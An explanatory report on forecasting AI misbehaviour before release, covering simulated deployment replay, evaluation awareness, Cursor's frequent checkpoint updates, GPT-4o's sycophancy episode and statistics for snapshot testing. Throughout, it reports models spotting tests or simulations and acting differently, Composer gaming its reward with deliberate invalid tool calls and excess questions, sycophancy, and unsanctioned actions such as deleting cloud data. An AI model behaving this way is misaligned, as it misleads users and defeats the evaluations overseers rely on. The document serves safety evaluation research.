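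To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the shared opening of a task followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and asked which ending was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no aids and 49.5% when the imitator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The rise is large, but it depends on the judge. The researchers had tuned the instructions for both the imitator and the judge over eight rounds, and a better judge might still have seen a difference. OpenAI later reported a similar test in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where the judge took the simulated session for the real one in 47.5% of comparisons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% with a newer judge.

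A session can also look real and still contain too much or too little misbehaviour. In a more direct test, GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks with the imitation tools. Its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions and, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars". The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 on coding tasks but doesn't compare them with its later behaviour.

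OpenAI now uses the method to compare models before staff use them. It replayed 54,218 Codex tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's sessions and 34 of Astra's. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A flaw in the simulation could make both rates wrong, but it would distort the comparison only if it affected one model more than the other, because both had the same tasks and simulated tools.

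### Whether the models recognised a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways on conversations generated by GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation was real or an evaluation. One monitor looked for explicit reasoning about being tested for alignment, and another looked for metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

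| Measure | Live traffic | Simulated deployment | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Explicit reasoning about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replayed conversations look real because nearly everything in them is real. The judge recognized traditional tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. When it mistook live traffic for an evaluation, the user was usually testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

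All three rates were slightly lower in simulation than in live use. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which shares the paper's title, offers an explanation. Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, lead a model to reason about whether it is being tested. The commenter thinks this is why such reasoning is rarer in simulations that don't imitate tools.

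Newer models may notice more often that tools are simulated. In the Codex comparison, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that several models produced the original sessions, so the difference isn't due to the simulation alone. In the same report, rates of metagaming were almost identical in live and simulated traffic. Excluding tasks in which either model voiced awareness did not reduce Astra's advantage over Sol, which was 57% fewer serious flags on the remaining tasks and 53% fewer on all tasks. However, a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

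The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a stronger form of this problem when it wrote its own cybersecurity scenarios instead of replaying users' work and had other models imitate every tool. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Astra often reasoned about whether parts of the environment were simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models tested considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, and did so in a majority of their runs. Many runs contained both statements that the services were real and statements that they weren't.

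The test's forecast could overstate the danger if the model thinks nothing is real and takes risks it would avoid in live use, or understate it if the model suspects an alignment test and behaves better than usual. The Institute treats the size of these effects as an open question.

### Replay with public conversations

Only a company that holds users' conversations can repeat the main study, and no other developer seems to have published a replication by late November 2026. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had each of three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

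The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not much help with a close decision.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. WildChat rates correlated with live rates at 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. On the old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at roughly its live rate, although the behaviour was new with that model. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work as for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns.

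Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs evidence of uncertainty that the model didn't state in its answer, the error roughly tripled.

A fixed public set would be useful for testing a continually learning model, because every snapshot would receive the same conversations, so changes in users' requests couldn't affect the trend. But conversations from 2023 contain no requests that people make only because of something the system recently learned.

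### Rare and new behaviour

Replay can measure only behaviours that occur in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would miss it about 90% of the time. A developer still needs people or programs that deliberately try to cause such failures.

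The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour can miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one sample in 200. They therefore treated that rate as the lowest at which they could be confident of noticing a new kind. Their audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found none.

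A retrospective audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies found calculator hacking, so the method could have revealed it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about. They didn't test whether the audit finds every behaviour that appears ten times.

### Applying the results to a model that keeps learning

Replay is easier in some respects for a forked snapshot than for a new release, and harder in others. The recorded conversations come from almost the same system, so the old replies in each prefix should resemble what the fork would have written. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the change in traffic caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5, and two snapshots taken a week apart would normally differ less than two releases. This somewhat eases the worry that users adapt to a changing system. However, the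 result comes from a single pair of releases of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn that it provides no evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

Replay is also less useful as a forecast when differences are smaller. The simulation predicted the direction of small changes little better than chance, and was usually less accurate than assuming nothing had changed. A developer comparing closely spaced snapshots may often see changes this small. Running both snapshots on the same prefixes helps, because errors that affect both largely cancel out. OpenAI compares models this way in its GPT-5.6 report.

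The study's breakdown of errors has no term for learning, but it is easy to add one. Let A be the snapshot and B the live system's later state. Let P be the traffic from before the snapshot and Q the traffic at the later time. Then

r(A → P) / r(B) = [ r(A → P) / r(A → Q) ] × [ r(A → Q) / r(B → Q) ] × [ r(B → Q) / r(B) ].

The left side is the forecast divided by the later live rate. The ratios on the right give the effects of changed traffic, drift and the test environment. For a model that doesn't learn, A and B are the same, the middle ratio is 1, and the other two correspond to the errors that Williams and colleagues measured.

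For example, suppose the forecast is 20 harmful replies per 100,000. The old snapshot produces 25 on the new traffic, a copy of the later system produces 40 on the same traffic, and the live system produces 50. The ratios of each rate to the next are 0.8, 0.625 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.4, or 20 divided by 50. Drift was the largest source of error. To find that out, the developer has to keep the old snapshot and run it again on the new conversations, so the calculation can explain an error only after it has happened.

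The study is most informative about the test environment, one of the four parts of transfer error. It reduces sampling error by using very large samples, but it leaves out drift. It also provides little evidence on incomplete copying, because OpenAI didn't have to reproduce anything the model had learned from its users. A fork with a memory store would need the notes from the start of each conversation, much as the coding tests needed the code from that moment. If it had today's notes instead, it might read how a customer's problem was eventually solved before answering the first message.

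Removing personal details creates another difficulty. OpenAI suspected that it had led the grader to report fabrications where there were none. In a system that keeps notes, software might replace a customer's name in the conversation but not in the notes, and the fork would then fail to connect the two.

Testing one reply at a time also leaves out how users would react to what the fork has learned. For the furniture shop's agent, the measured rate per reply could be accurate for each recorded message and still be a poor estimate of how many customers would receive an improper refund.

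Finally, learning could change how well the graders work. Several of them read the chain of thought to decide whether a model knowingly misled someone, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did. If updates made a live system's reasoning less explicit, the measured rate of deception could fall even though the system misled users as often as before. A developer can check for this by having people grade a sample from each snapshot using only the visible replies and actions.

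## What deployed systems with frequent updates show

OpenAI's replay study checked its forecasts against models that stayed fixed between releases. Cursor, by contrast, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, several times a day and tests each version before users receive it. This is the closest public example of interval testing on a live product, although all the published figures come from Cursor.

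### A new checkpoint every five hours

Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle with five stages:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how the weights should change and applies the changes, which produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites and looks for regressions, meaning anything it does significantly worse than before.
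5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting data from it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Composer learns almost entirely from its own recent replies. Jackson and colleagues say that learning from an older checkpoint's replies would be harder and more likely to reinforce a behaviour that no longer helps.

Cursor serves the same checkpoint it tests, and the weights don't change until the next checkpoint replaces it. Incomplete copying and drift should therefore add little to the transfer error, and each result has to hold for only a few hours. But a developer can work this way only if updates arrive in batches. The furniture shop's agent writes a note after every conversation, so there is no finished version to test.

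Copying the weights exactly is no longer a serious obstacle. In Sequoia Capital's podcast transcript *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains how engineers moved new weights between data centres while training Composer 2. A full copy is a terabyte, but each training step changes only some of the weights. The engineers therefore sent a compressed record of the differences, perhaps a twentieth of the size, and rebuilt identical weights at the other end, usually in under a minute.

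Even with identical weights, the training software and the serving software sometimes gave very different probabilities for the same token. Each layer of Composer 2, a mixture-of-experts model, has 384 blocks of weights and uses only eight of them for any one token. A rounding difference in the fifth decimal place can change which blocks are used. The engineers reduced the problem by having the serving software record which blocks it had used. Developers who test forks of such a model could keep the same record and use it to find where a fork's calculations differ from the live system's.

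### What Cursor measures before and after release

CursorBench, one of the evaluation suites, draws its tasks from real sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to Naman Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026). A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a request and a working solution. Jain says that CursorBench's rankings match developers' experience with the models better than those of public benchmarks. That comparison covers different models. Two checkpoints made five hours apart are much more alike, so CursorBench may rank them less reliably.

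Cursor replaces the tasks every few months to keep up with what developers ask for. After an update in May 2026, Jain warned readers to compare scores only within one version of the suite.

Cursor also uses A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time, to measure how users respond. In tests of an improved Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

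The shorter wait may explain part of the improvement in follow-ups, since users respond to speed. According to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper from Booking.com, the travel site deliberately slowed its pages and found that about 30% more latency reduced conversion, the share of visitors who make a booking, by about 0.5%. An evaluation that grades only the content of replies would not detect an effect like this.

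Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes or margins of error for the A/B tests, or compare any checkpoint's evaluation scores with its later results among users. Cursor presumably has both for hundreds of checkpoints, and they would be the most direct evidence of how well a snapshot's results transfer. Without that comparison, the A/B figures show that the process improved the product by Cursor's own measures, but not that the evaluation suites predicted the improvement.

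### How Composer exploited its rewards

Twice, Composer found a way to avoid bad rewards without writing better code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting the invalid calls as failures.

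A test of correctness could easily miss such a habit. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in a suite are hard, and a model solves only 10% of those. If it gives up on all the hard tasks, its overall score falls by just two percentage points, which might look like noise. Counting invalid tool calls would reveal the change immediately, but only if someone thought to count them.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible, but the reward didn't discourage asking too much, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls.

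In principle, a frozen fork could have shown the same fall in editing, but the test would need the vague requests that real users write and a simulated user to answer the model's questions. Monitoring detected the change, but the episode doesn't prove that snapshots can't detect changes of this kind, since Jain says that Cursor's offline tests cover interaction as well as correctness.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and complain when it goes badly. This argument is reasonable for broken edits, but much weaker when users can't see the fault, such as a subtle security hole, or when they like it.

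### Tab's faster cycle

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a smaller model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next action. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle, so a faulty checkpoint could affect many users even if Cursor replaced it in the next cycle.

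They illustrate the training with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated, but this version makes clear how directly the developer's numbers set the model's behaviour. Doubling the cost of a rejection to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 40%.

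The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

The training method requires fresh data from the current model, and Cursor gets it by serving each new checkpoint to users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe no separate evaluation before each rollout. The record for Tab therefore includes behaviour after rollout, but no results from testing the snapshot beforehand to compare it with.

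### Models that recognise a simulation

Cursor's experience is also relevant to how realistic a sandbox has to be. In the podcast, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake or real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. He says that when it recognises a fake environment, it tries tricks that earn a better reward. Cursor built its own system of virtual machines to imitate users' computers more closely.

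Cassano gives no figures and is talking about training environments, not the tests that Cursor runs before each release. If Composer also cheated more in those tests, a fork would look worse than the live system is. That error could change as the model learns, so evaluators can't assume that a single correction will last.

Dzhulgakov notes that a model in a simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, but it gets only one attempt at a real user's request.

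### An update that did well in tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI had prepared several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

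The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

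The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI released the same model it had tested, with unchanged weights, so neither drift nor a missing file explains the failure. The evaluations may have been accurate about everything they measured, but none of them measured sycophancy, and copying the model more faithfully would not have fixed that. OpenAI watched what happened after release but published no rate of sycophantic replies before and after, so the size of the change is unknown.

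The A/B test included real users, but its result was misleading. People often enjoy agreement at the time, even if it serves them badly later. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained to win approval, because the same bias affects both the test and the training.

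GPT-4o's update was a single release. A system that learns continually from thumbs-up ratings would face the same pressure, but with no launch date to prompt a review. OpenAI issued its emergency prompt about three days after rollout. A live system updating at Cursor's pace would go through about fifteen updates in that time, each trained on feedback from users who had been talking to an increasingly agreeable model. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready to restore, which the developer of a continual learner would have only if it had saved a snapshot.

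Testing a snapshot would help in such a case because the snapshot contains all the accumulated changes, so the test can expose a problem that appears only when they combine. The snapshot should also include users' memories, since OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse.

### The spread of goblins

A rewarded habit can also spread to users the developer didn't mean to affect. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality.

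OpenAI investigated after complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include it in their check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and that of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming. The cause became clearer only after GPT-5.4 came out the following March. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI then checked the reward used to train that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than replies to the same problems that didn't.

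OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that character. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some rewarded replies contain goblins, and later training reuses such replies as examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried that model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

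OpenAI measured the habit in live traffic over several releases, so the later behaviour is well documented. But it had not used a test to forecast the habit, and it had not found the problem through a failed evaluation. The models were also separate releases, months apart. A system that learns from its own approved replies would have a similar loop inside its update rule, and the habit could grow in much smaller steps.

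That would affect which snapshots a developer should compare. Suppose a word appears in one reply per thousand and becomes 3% more common with every update. After 34 updates, or about a week at one update every five hours, it would be 2.7 times as common, which is close to the rise OpenAI saw. The developer would need about nine million replies from each snapshot to detect a single 3% step at two standard errors, but only about 10,000 from each to detect the difference between last week's snapshot and this week's. In samples of that size, the word would appear in roughly 10 replies from last week's snapshot and 27 from this week's. A release process that compares each version only with the one before could therefore approve all 34 updates without detecting the increase.

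The developer also has to look for the right word. They could compare the frequency of every word in the two sets of replies, which takes little work and would probably have put "goblin" near the top of the list. This comparison would miss a change in judgement that doesn't affect vocabulary.

### Offline and live results in recommender systems

Companies that recommend products or articles have compared offline predictions with live results for years. The best-documented comparison is *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), which covers 39 live A/B tests at one company and a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, the researchers tried to predict how the new recommender would change a click-based measure, using only the log from the group that saw the old one, and then compared the prediction with the live result.

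They used importance weighting and capped the largest weights, which reduces noise but introduces bias. In one example, they wanted to detect a 1% change. The cap had to be below about 100 to keep the noise acceptable and above 10²³ to guarantee a small bias, so no cap met both requirements.

A common correction scales the result up to replace the weight lost through the cap. The researchers show how this can fail. Suppose a tenth of customers are registered and bring in 10 units each, while the others bring in 1, for an average of 1.9. A new recommender raises the figure for registered customers to 12, so the true average becomes 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the rest, the corrected estimate is

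(0.1 × 12 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8.

The new recommender is better but appears worse. Corrections for groups of similar cases, or for each case separately, reduce this error. The four methods compared as follows:

| Method | Correlation with live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights only | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
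| One overall correction | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Correction for each group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Correction for each case | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Even with the best method, nearly half of the predicted improvements weren't real, and its correlation of 0.49 with live results accounts for only about a quarter of their variation. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the live tests, because clicks are rare. Depending on the method, the same logs gave correlations ranging from slightly negative to moderately positive.

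These recommenders didn't need to be copied into a sandbox, and each prediction covered the same period as its live test. The comparison therefore leaves out drift, which would also affect a developer who relied on the result a week later. The paper also focuses on missed improvements, because a company that never launches a better recommender loses money for a long time. In a safety test, missing a deterioration is usually worse, and the published rates don't cover that mistake.

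At Booking.com, models that did better offline didn't reliably do better in randomised trials. *150 successful machine learning models* includes a chart of such comparisons, which Motohashi (2019) summarises as showing no correlation in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the paper. The paper lists possible reasons. There may be no more value to gain, or the model may increase clicks that don't lead to bookings. Very accurate predictions can also put people off, and the old and new models may agree so often that few customers notice a difference.

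Motohashi illustrates this last case with a model that is right 80% of the time. If its successor corrects half of the errors and makes new ones in 5% of cases, the two models differ in only 15%. Booking.com restricts its trials to cases where the models disagree. The same approach would help with forks, since two snapshots taken close together will agree on most requests, and nearly all the evidence of change is in the rest.

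*Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (2023) describes research on the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch, where a recommender that picked articles at random did significantly better with live readers than offline tests had indicated. A follow-up study found no general formula for predicting live performance from five offline measures.

Offline measures can still be useful. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that offline scores correlated with performance in use. But improvements in offline scores brought diminishing gains in use, and the ranking of the recommenders changed with the amount of initial data. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used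 a large live experiment at the retailer OTTO to establish significant links between offline measures and click-through rate, conversion and units sold. A developer of a continually learning model would likewise have to find out which tests predict live behaviour, and check again after the system or its users change.

### Failures that nobody noticed

None of the accounts from Cursor and OpenAI describes a specific failure that an automated test caught before release. Such tests may still have caught some, because a checkpoint that fails stage four of Cursor's cycle never reaches users, and Cursor hasn't published how many it has rejected. The early warnings on record came from people using the models, namely the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off and the employees who noticed goblins in GPT-5.5's output. The employees already knew from earlier releases what to look for.

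Live monitoring and users' reports revealed the fall in Composer's editing, GPT-4o's sycophancy and the first goblins, all of which were easy to see once they had grown. But slightly less secure code would not reduce the number of edits users keep, and a user who receives bad medical advice may never connect it with the harm. Cassano points out that monitoring also gets no feedback from users who find a model bad and leave. The published cases are therefore mostly failures that users could recognise and stayed to report, at companies that chose to write about them. Outsiders can't check for others because they have no access to the production systems, as Hidasi and Czapp (2023) note in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*.

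A developer who tests forks while monitoring the live system can roughly estimate how many failures both methods have missed. The calculation is the one biologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping, based on how many animals are caught both times. If snapshot tests find 12 failures, monitoring independently finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The developer has found 18 of them, so about 12 remain. The estimate will be too low if conspicuous failures are more likely to be on both lists, as they usually are. It also excludes failures that neither method could detect, as would have been the case with goblins before anyone thought to search for the word.

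## How often to take a copy, and when its results expire

Tests on a snapshot can only find failures that were present when the developer took it. The live system keeps learning while the tests run, and the developer can't test what it learns until the next snapshot. The developer therefore has to choose how often to take a snapshot and how long to rely on each set of results.

### How old the results are

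Cursor's coding model can update every five hours. If tests of a live system that updates this often take 24 hours, the results describe a version that is about five updates old. If staff need another day to read the transcripts, that version is about ten updates old before anyone acts.

These results have to last until the next set is ready. With a copy every D days and tests that take L days, the newest results come from a copy that is between L and L + D days old. For weekly copies and one day of testing, the range is one to eight days, or about 5 to 38 updates.

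The same numbers determine how soon the developer discovers a lasting change. On average, the change waits D/2 days for the next copy and L more for the tests, which is 4.5 days in this example. If each test has only a probability q of detecting the change, the average delay becomes

D·(1/q − ½) + L,

or 11.5 days when q is 50%. A temporary change may escape altogether. If it lasts two days, weekly copies have a 29% chance of including it. Copying at random times also helps, because a developer who always copies on Monday morning could keep missing behaviour that appears only with weekend traffic.

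A developer with a fixed budget can run a few large tests or many small ones. Suppose the budget is 7,000 harmful requests a week, the tests take a day, and the system's compliance rate rises from a well-established 3% to 4%:

| Schedule | False alarms | Chance that one test detects the rise | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 requests once a week | One in 20 weeks | 99.8% | 4.5 days |
| 1,000 requests a day | One in 3 weeks | 57% | 2.2 days |
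| 1,000 requests a day, stricter threshold | One in 20 weeks | 30% | 3.8 days |

Small daily tests find this change sooner, even with a threshold strict enough to give no more false alarms than the weekly test. But the developer has to build and check seven times as many forks, which could cost more than the requests.

### How many requests a rare failure needs

Small tests are of little use for rare failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n, a bound found by setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 replies therefore takes about 300,000 replies from each snapshot, with no failures among them. If there is one failure, the same bound takes about 474,000 replies in total. Testing 300,000 replies per snapshot would require 15.6 million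 replies a year for weekly snapshots, and more than 500 million for a new checkpoint every five hours.

Pooling results from several snapshots saves money, but it gives a tight limit only on their average failure rate. If ten snapshots give 30,000 replies each with no failures, the pooled results show that the average rate was below 1 in 100,000, while the newest snapshot's own results show only that its rate was below about 1 in 10,000. If the failure first appeared in that snapshot at a rate of 1 in 15,000, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no failures in its 30,000 replies.

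Different tests can run on different schedules. For example, a developer might check refusals every day with 1,000 requests and search for rare failures once a month with 300,000. The rare-failure results could then be weeks old, so the developer would have to report their age separately.

### Avoiding false alarms

If a developer tests 20 snapshots of an unchanged system, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. At the same rate, testing 20 behaviours every week would produce about 52 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate one false alarm a week may stop taking alarms seriously.

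The simplest remedy is for the developer to repeat the test with new requests on a fresh fork of the same snapshot. If an alarm counts only when both tests raise it, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. However, the second test will often miss small real changes.

A sequential test combines the evidence from successive snapshots. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The developer keeps a running total,

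S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − m − k),

where x(i) is the number of failures in snapshot i, m is the normal number, and k is an allowance, usually half the increase that the developer wants to detect. Chance variation keeps returning the total to zero, while a small lasting increase adds to it each time. The developer investigates when the total passes a chosen limit.

Take the furniture shop's agent, which normally grants 27 of 800 improper refunds, with a standard deviation of about 5. The developer sets k at 2.5 and the limit at 20:

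| Week | Improper refunds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 33 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 | 34 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 35 | 23 |

No week reaches the 36 refunds that a single test at the 5% level would need, but the running total passes its limit in week 8. A jump to 58 refunds, like the shop's in March, would have passed that limit immediately.

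If the counts follow a bell curve, these settings give a false alarm about once in 336 snapshots. They detect a lasting rise of five refunds after about 8 snapshots on average. Testing each snapshot separately with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 snapshots to detect the same rise.

CUSUM needs an accurate baseline. If the agent's normal count is really 30, the total will tend to climb even though nothing has changed. A single test of 800 requests could easily be wrong by that much, so the developer should measure the baseline with several thousand requests. The developer has to measure it again after any change to the sandbox.

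### Copying when something changes

A clock treats a quiet week and a week of heavy attacks alike. A trigger starts a new copy when there is some sign that the system has changed, so it can direct testing to where it is needed, but each sign has its own blind spots:

| Reason for taking a copy | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The weights have moved a set distance from the last tested snapshot | A small move that affects refusals, or any change in notes or tools |
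| Replies to a fixed set of prompts have diverged from the tested snapshot's | Changes that those prompts don't bring out |
| The system has learned from a set number of new examples or notes | One influential note |
| A live monitor has raised an alarm | Harm that the monitor doesn't recognise, or that no user has yet provoked |
| A set time has passed | Changes that come and go between copies |

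Weight distance is cheap to calculate but hard to translate into behaviour for a large model. Comparing replies is more direct. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one prompt is

Σ p(y)·ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the old and new systems give reply y, and Σ adds up the possible replies.

An average of this measure can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are harmful requests, and the system's refusal rate on them falls from 99% to 95%. The system now complies with them five times as often, but this change adds only about 0.0005 to the average. If the system also opens its replies to all 1,000 prompts with a greeting 45% of the time instead of 50%, that change adds about 0.005, or ten times as much. The developer therefore needs separate limits for harmful requests and other important groups of prompts.

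Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests checking the model's internal structure after each batch of updates. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check whether those features were still intact. This might reveal damage before behaviour changed, and would avoid searching through every possible prompt. But current methods describe fixed models, and Barez acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

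For now, it makes sense to set a maximum interval between copies and to list events that trigger an earlier one. Results would expire at the end of the interval or at the first such event, whichever came sooner. Barez also wants regulators to require "validity horizons", so that readers of an evaluation know how long its results are meant to last.

Past snapshots can help set the time limit. If a rate's weekly changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, with rises and falls equally likely, the standard deviation of the total change after T weeks is 0.5·√T. A developer who can tolerate an error of 3 points at two standard deviations could rely on a result for nine weeks. If the rate instead rises by 0.5 points every week, the limit is six weeks. Neither calculation allows for a sudden change, such as the one Schreiber and Goldstein saw in DeepSeek-V3.1. A long time limit is therefore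 safe only if the triggers work.

### When every user has a separate copy

How much work testing takes depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. Chan imagines half the world's adults each having an assistant that continually learns about its owner's life. That would be about three billion separately adapted systems. Nobody could test each of them thoroughly, so a developer would have to test only a sample.

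A fixed number of requests gives a more precise estimate of the overall rate when it is spread over more copies. Suppose copies comply with an average of 3% of harmful requests, and the rate varies between copies with a standard deviation of 4 points. Sending 100 requests to each of 100 copies gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.43 points. Sending 10 requests to each of 1,000 copies halves the error to 0.21 points.

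Ten requests are too few to judge an individual copy, though. A copy that complies with 20% of harmful requests would refuse all ten about 11% of the time, while one with the normal 3% rate would comply at least once 26% of the time. The developer could use the ten requests as a screen, then test more thoroughly any copy that complied with at least one.

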